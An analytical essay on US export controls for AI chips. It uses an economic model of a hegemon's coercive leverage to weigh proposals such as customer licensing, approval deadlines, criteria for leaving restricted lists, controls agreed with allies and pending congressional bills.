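In their model, one dominant country, the hegemon, sells an input that foreign companies can only partly replace. Let V be a company's profit with the input and V° its profit without it. The hegemon can demand something costly in return for access, such as money, a change of suppliers or a political concession. If meeting the demand costs the company T, it agrees as long as

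V − T ≥ V°.

The hegemon can demand at most V − V°, and in the model it demands all of it. The company is left with V° whether it agrees or not, so its government concentrates on raising V° by subsidising a domestic alternative and restricting the hegemon's product. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely and the hegemon gains nothing from its power.

The hegemon can prevent this by promising to take only a fixed share, μ, of V. The company then keeps (1 − μ)V and benefits from using the hegemon's product well. Clayton and colleagues prove that the promise makes both the hegemon and its customers better off if μ is small enough.

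A hypothetical buyer has a business worth 100 with American chips and 60 without them. Washington can demand concessions worth 40, leaving the buyer with 60. If the buyer spends 10 on an alternative, the business is worth 75 without American chips but only 90 with them. Washington can then demand only 15, and the buyer has 65 left after paying for the alternative, so the investment is worthwhile. If Washington had promised to take no more than a fifth of the business's value, the buyer would have kept 80 and had no reason to invest, and Washington would have received 20 instead of 15.

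The result assumes that there is only one hegemon, so no rival makes a competing offer. It also assumes that the hegemon's offers are take-it-or-leave-it and that governments can't reverse their earlier investments. The simplest version describes financial services, which become more useful as more people use them. That is also true of Nvidia's CUDA software, but less so of the chips themselves.

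The model also assumes that the hegemon keeps its promise. In the example, Washington could break its word and demand 40 once the buyer has decided against an alternative. A promise is therefore worth little unless something such as a statute, a contract or an agreement with other governments makes it hard to break.

The simple model does not include an enemy to whom the hegemon wants to deny the product. Washington does want to deny chips to China, so the argument for restraint applies to how Washington treats other buyers, such as Germany or Malaysia, rather than China.

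Clayton and colleagues also find that power rises steeply as a supplier approaches total control. If it controls a share ω of a country's foreign supply, withdrawing that supply multiplies the cost of foreign inputs by

(1 ÷ (1 − ω))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)),

where σ measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. With σ set at 3 for illustration, losing a supplier with a 95% share makes foreign inputs 4.5 times as expensive, and losing one with 85% makes them 2.6 times as expensive. A fairly small second supplier can therefore greatly reduce a buyer's exposure. But the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can fill every order at today's prices, which Huawei cannot do.

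### What is already in rules and bills

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit sales of AI chips to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment. Eastland reports that congressional leaders have cleared all three for the final defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted in November that the administration had commented on the measures but not endorsed them.

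The table shows where eight proposals stood in early December 2026. The entries for the AI OVERWATCH Act describe the April Senate text, which senators later revised.

| Proposal | What the buyer fears | Status |
|---|---|---|
| License customers instead of countries | Refusal because of where the buyer is | In force for listed buyers in the Emirates |
| Presume approval and set a deadline | Delay | BIS announced a presumption in 2023; 30-day deadline for applications to join the Emirati list |
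| Treat allied and US-owned data centres alike | Having to rent from an American competitor | AI OVERWATCH would make Commerce consider it |
| Give notice and protect installed chips | New rules after the purchase | Limited transition periods in the November rule |
| Publish criteria for leaving a restricted list | Restrictions with no end | No such criteria in AI OVERWATCH |
| Agree controls with allies | Sudden decisions by Washington alone | MATCH would press allies to align |
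| Add enforcement staff and data | Suspicion of a whole country | Chip Security Act would add data |
| Limit executive changes by statute | Rules that change with politics | AI OVERWATCH would limit easing towards China |

### Approving companies, and doing it on time

When licensing applies to a whole country, an honest Malaysian bank has to wait because other companies in Malaysia have smuggled chips. BIS could instead vet the bank once and let its later orders through as long as the bank keeps to the conditions. CSIS has proposed faster access for companies that volunteer for verification, and the Emirati list already works roughly this way.

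The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) contains a more detailed scheme, but only for American companies. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to most countries without a licence if it kept ownership and control of them. The company would need secure buildings and networks, strict customer checks and an annual audit or attestation. Investors based in China and other countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. A Malaysian operator could meet all those conditions, but it could not realistically meet another, which forbids a company to put most of its AI computing power outside the United States.

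Under customer licensing, BIS may approve the wrong company. Megaspeed was the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and a standing approval would have let it keep ordering until somebody revoked the approval. Customer licensing would need regular audits, location checks and a power to suspend a company quickly. Without these, it could let more chips reach China than a country licence does.

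Approval also has to come in time to be useful. BIS said in 2023 that it would presume approval for the Gulf states, but it still held up large shipments there. The presumption would be worth more if an order from a vetted company counted as approved unless BIS gave a specific reason against it within, say, 30 days. The Malaysian cloud company in the earlier example would lose about $2.2 million in revenue during a 30-day wait, compared with $13 million during a six-month wait.

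Khawam (2026) warns in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that complex licensing even for close allies could push them towards Chinese suppliers. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges the government to export chips "aggressively" to allies and democratic partners. Neither proposes a deadline for licensing decisions. The AI OVERWATCH text sets one only for refusals. During a temporary freeze, Commerce would have to reject each application to export to China or another country of concern within one business day.

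Automatic approval could let through orders that an overworked agency had not checked. BIS could reduce that risk by applying the deadline only to vetted companies and pausing it while waiting for information from an applicant.

CNAS also argues that, in a shortage, every chip sold to China is one fewer for American and allied buyers. In March 2026, when sales of the H200 to China stalled, Nvidia moved factory capacity at TSMC to its newer Vera Rubin chips. But OpenAI, Google and other American companies had confirmed orders for those chips, so refusing sales to China does not by itself get more chips to allied buyers. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before those in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, but it gave allied customers no such priority. Congress left the Act out of last year's defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Congress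 Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025).

Equal treatment would extend the exemption for American-owned data centres to allied owners who met the same security standards. A research institute in Singapore could then own its chips or rent them from a local company, instead of renting from an American company whose service Washington could stop the same day. The AI OVERWATCH text requires Commerce only to "consider options" for including certain allied countries. It also defines allies by a BIS list as it stood on 1 January 2026, six months before BIS added the Emirates.

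Washington would lose some legal control if it treated allied and American owners equally, because prosecutors can reach an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. BIS could require allied owners to accept inspections and keep records where American investigators could get them. These requirements would not fully replace having an American parent, but they would address the main risk, that nobody can find out where the chips went.

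### Notice, installed chips and a way off the list

BIS keeps notice short so that Chinese buyers cannot stockpile. That reason is much weaker when a buyer in a friendly country signed its contract before the new rule was known. BIS could let such contracts go ahead, up to the quantity already ordered, and give new orders no grace period. It could also promise that lawfully installed chips will keep receiving repairs, spare parts and software keys.

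This would help even buyers who expect stricter rules, because, as in the earlier switching example, warning reduces the loss from an interruption.

The promise should cover the machine and its existing use, but not a new Chinese tenant. Otherwise an operator could fill a data hall with chips before a rule takes effect and rent them to a Chinese developer afterwards. Some diversion would still happen under old contracts, and BIS would have to accept that or inspect those sites first.

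Congress has already made a small concession of this kind for chip-making equipment. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland reports that the revised version would let them do so with American permission.

A government whose country is under a licence requirement needs to know how to get it lifted. The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act lets the secretary of state add some countries to its list of countries of concern by publishing a notice, but it sets no test for removing them. The Emirates won better treatment from BIS only after a war and more than a trillion dollars of investment, so their example gives Thailand little guidance.

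BIS could turn the factors it uses to judge licence applications under the November rule into a test for leaving the list. A country might leave once it had passed a law against unauthorised re-exports, answered American requests for records within a fixed time and let inspectors account for 98% of a random sample of chips for two years. These figures are illustrative, but a ministry in Bangkok could plan around figures like them.

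A government might meet the test and then relax, so the test should also include conditions for putting a country back on the list. Even a country with a real smuggling problem could pass. If Malaysia had 100,000 chips and smugglers had taken 500, it could easily pass a 98% test. Inspectors would still have to pursue individual suspects.

### Controls shared with the other chip-making countries

The United States shares control of the chip supply chain with its allies. Taiwan makes the processors for AI chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and the Netherlands and Japan make essential factory equipment. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) points out that Clayton and colleagues leave aside where in the trade network a hegemon's power originates. For AI chips, much of that power lies with these allies.

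Washington has had some success in getting allies to act together. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. In his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) calls this the clearest example of a control that worked. Japan restricted its own chip-making equipment in 2023. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China other tools, parts and servicing.

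The MATCH Act would give allies eight months to align with US controls before the United States imposed controls on their companies itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). The act would cover most of the older machines that ASML can still sell to China. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share of revenue at Japan's Tokyo Electron and America's Applied Materials. Those sales help pay for the research that keeps these companies ahead of Chinese rivals.

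Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that Washington must acknowledge and offset these uneven costs if it wants allies to keep cooperating. That seems right, but the MATCH Act's deadline is much closer to the take-it-or-leave-it offer in the coercion model. A Dutch company facing that deadline would have reason to remove American parts from its machines, as Alcatel tried to do with satellites.

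Joint controls would deny China more than American controls alone, because they would close the gaps Feith describes. But they would take longer to agree on, and one reluctant government could block a new restriction. Meanwhile, China would keep working on substitutes. Local suppliers' share of chip-making equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

If controls were joint, so that several governments had to agree before anyone cut off Indonesia, a dispute with the United States alone would be less dangerous for Indonesian buyers. But if those governments did agree, the buyers would have almost nowhere else to get chips. Clayton and colleagues estimate that a coalition including the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan has much more economic power than the United States alone. Third countries would therefore gain from joint controls only if the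 members also agreed to limit how they use them.

Chatham House wants the United States and its partners to agree on shared controls at several levels, including large-scale training and cloud access, because evaders look for gaps between national systems. It also wants like-minded countries to build more of their own digital infrastructure, so that no single government controls every layer of it.

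### More inspectors and better records

CSIS recommends giving BIS more staff and better supply-chain data. BIS would then have less reason to treat whole countries as risky. In June, Feith asked senators to find out whether BIS had enough staff, technical expertise and intelligence support. He said additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade.

This proposal is unusual because it should both help honest buyers and deny China more chips. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000. If the median is right, stopping a fifth of that trade would have kept the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s out of China.

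The main cost of more inspectors is money, but they would help buyers only if BIS relaxed its treatment of companies that passed inspection. Their work could also be wasted, as it was for 17 months in the Megaspeed case.

### What Congress could fix in law

A statute is the strongest promise Washington can make by itself, because a president cannot repeal it alone. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put limits on chip sales to China into law. Under the April text, Commerce would have to refuse licences for data-centre chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's B300 (60,000). It could still license the H200 (15,800), but only after giving two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice and certifying that the sale would not harm national security.

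Congress could block such a sale only by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Khawam notes that the procedure comes from the law on arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions without ever stopping a sale. The notice would mostly make approvals slower and more visible.

The April text doesn't forbid the government from collecting a payment for the H200, so the 25% tariff could continue. But no payment could buy a licence for a stronger chip during the ban. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) puts the ban at 18 months in the revised version. A separate bill, the SAFE Chips Act, would extend the existing restrictions for more than two years, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

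These limits would mainly stop a president from easing controls on China. A cloud company in Bangkok worries about the reverse, a sudden new restriction on Thailand. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that dropping the Diffusion Rule left the legal authority behind it intact, so a president could impose something similar again. The Remote Access Security Act would add to that authority. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that the act would let Commerce require licenses for remote access where the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

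Congress could protect third-country buyers with the same kind of procedure. It could require 30 days' notice before Commerce restricts another friendly country, and make emergency restrictions expire after 60 days unless Commerce publishes its reasons. A smuggler could use those 30 days to ship chips, so the law would have to let BIS stop named companies immediately. The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act contains no such protection.

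Congress can also act abruptly. The same text would cancel every existing licence to send covered chips to China on the day the act became law. A bad statute is also hard to undo. Satellite makers had to wait until 2014 for relief from the 1998 law. A fixed expiry date would reduce that risk, because Congress would have to vote again to keep the law in force.

A former congressman who voted for the satellite law argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the three chip bills would repeat that law's mistake and could lead customers to avoid American technology. He is more persuasive about the MATCH and Chip Security Acts, which directly affect allied companies, than about AI OVERWATCH. The new licence requirement in AI OVERWATCH covers only countries of concern and companies based there, so a Brazilian hospital would not need another licence under it. His figure of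 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026 is also for sales in China, where Beijing was steering buyers towards Huawei.

### Would dependable rules be easier to evade?

The most serious objection to all these proposals is that smugglers can also plan around dependable rules. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below a published threshold. A Chinese developer can rent 750 H100s in Johor because the limit is about 758. Notice periods give smugglers time to buy, and approved companies are attractive fronts. On this view, officials can deny China chips only if they can act suddenly, on secret evidence and without explanation.

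Discretion also gives Washington influence over other governments. Malaysia might feel less pressure to pass its data-centre disclosure law if its companies were certain to get their chips without it. The coercion model also implies that a hegemon gains nothing from its power if it promises to make no demands.

Some of the objection is about who should decide. When a social media post called the AI OVERWATCH Act an attack on the president's authority, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied "Correct". That complaint is legally weak because, as Khawam points out, the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade.

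Officials had wide discretion over chip sales to China and used it to loosen the controls. According to a congressional committee cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Most of the chips never arrived, in large part because of Beijing. Alibaba and ByteDance suggested changes to the licence conditions through Nvidia, though it is unclear whether the Commerce Department accepted any.

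Sudden changes to the controls have also let chips through. When the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule without replacing it, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Southeast Asia could apparently buy Blackwell chips for months, Feith told the Senate. A planned repeal that restored the older restrictions on the same day would have avoided that gap.

A dependable rule can also be strict. The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act addresses chips like the H20 by barring licences for any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for less powerful ones that exceed density limits. A designer could still make a chip that falls below those limits, but it would be much weaker than an H200. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks no policy of selling AI chips to China can be both permissive and safe. He wants a complete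 ban, which would be stricter than the current policy and easier to predict.

Officials need freedom to act quickly against individual suspects, because publishing the evidence might expose an informant. They need it much less against whole friendly countries, where a mistake affects thousands of honest buyers. If Washington gave up that freedom for friendly countries, it would lose some influence over governments such as Malaysia's. It could keep much of that influence by tying fast approvals to published enforcement standards. A government would then know in advance what its companies stood to lose if it stopped checking its data centres.
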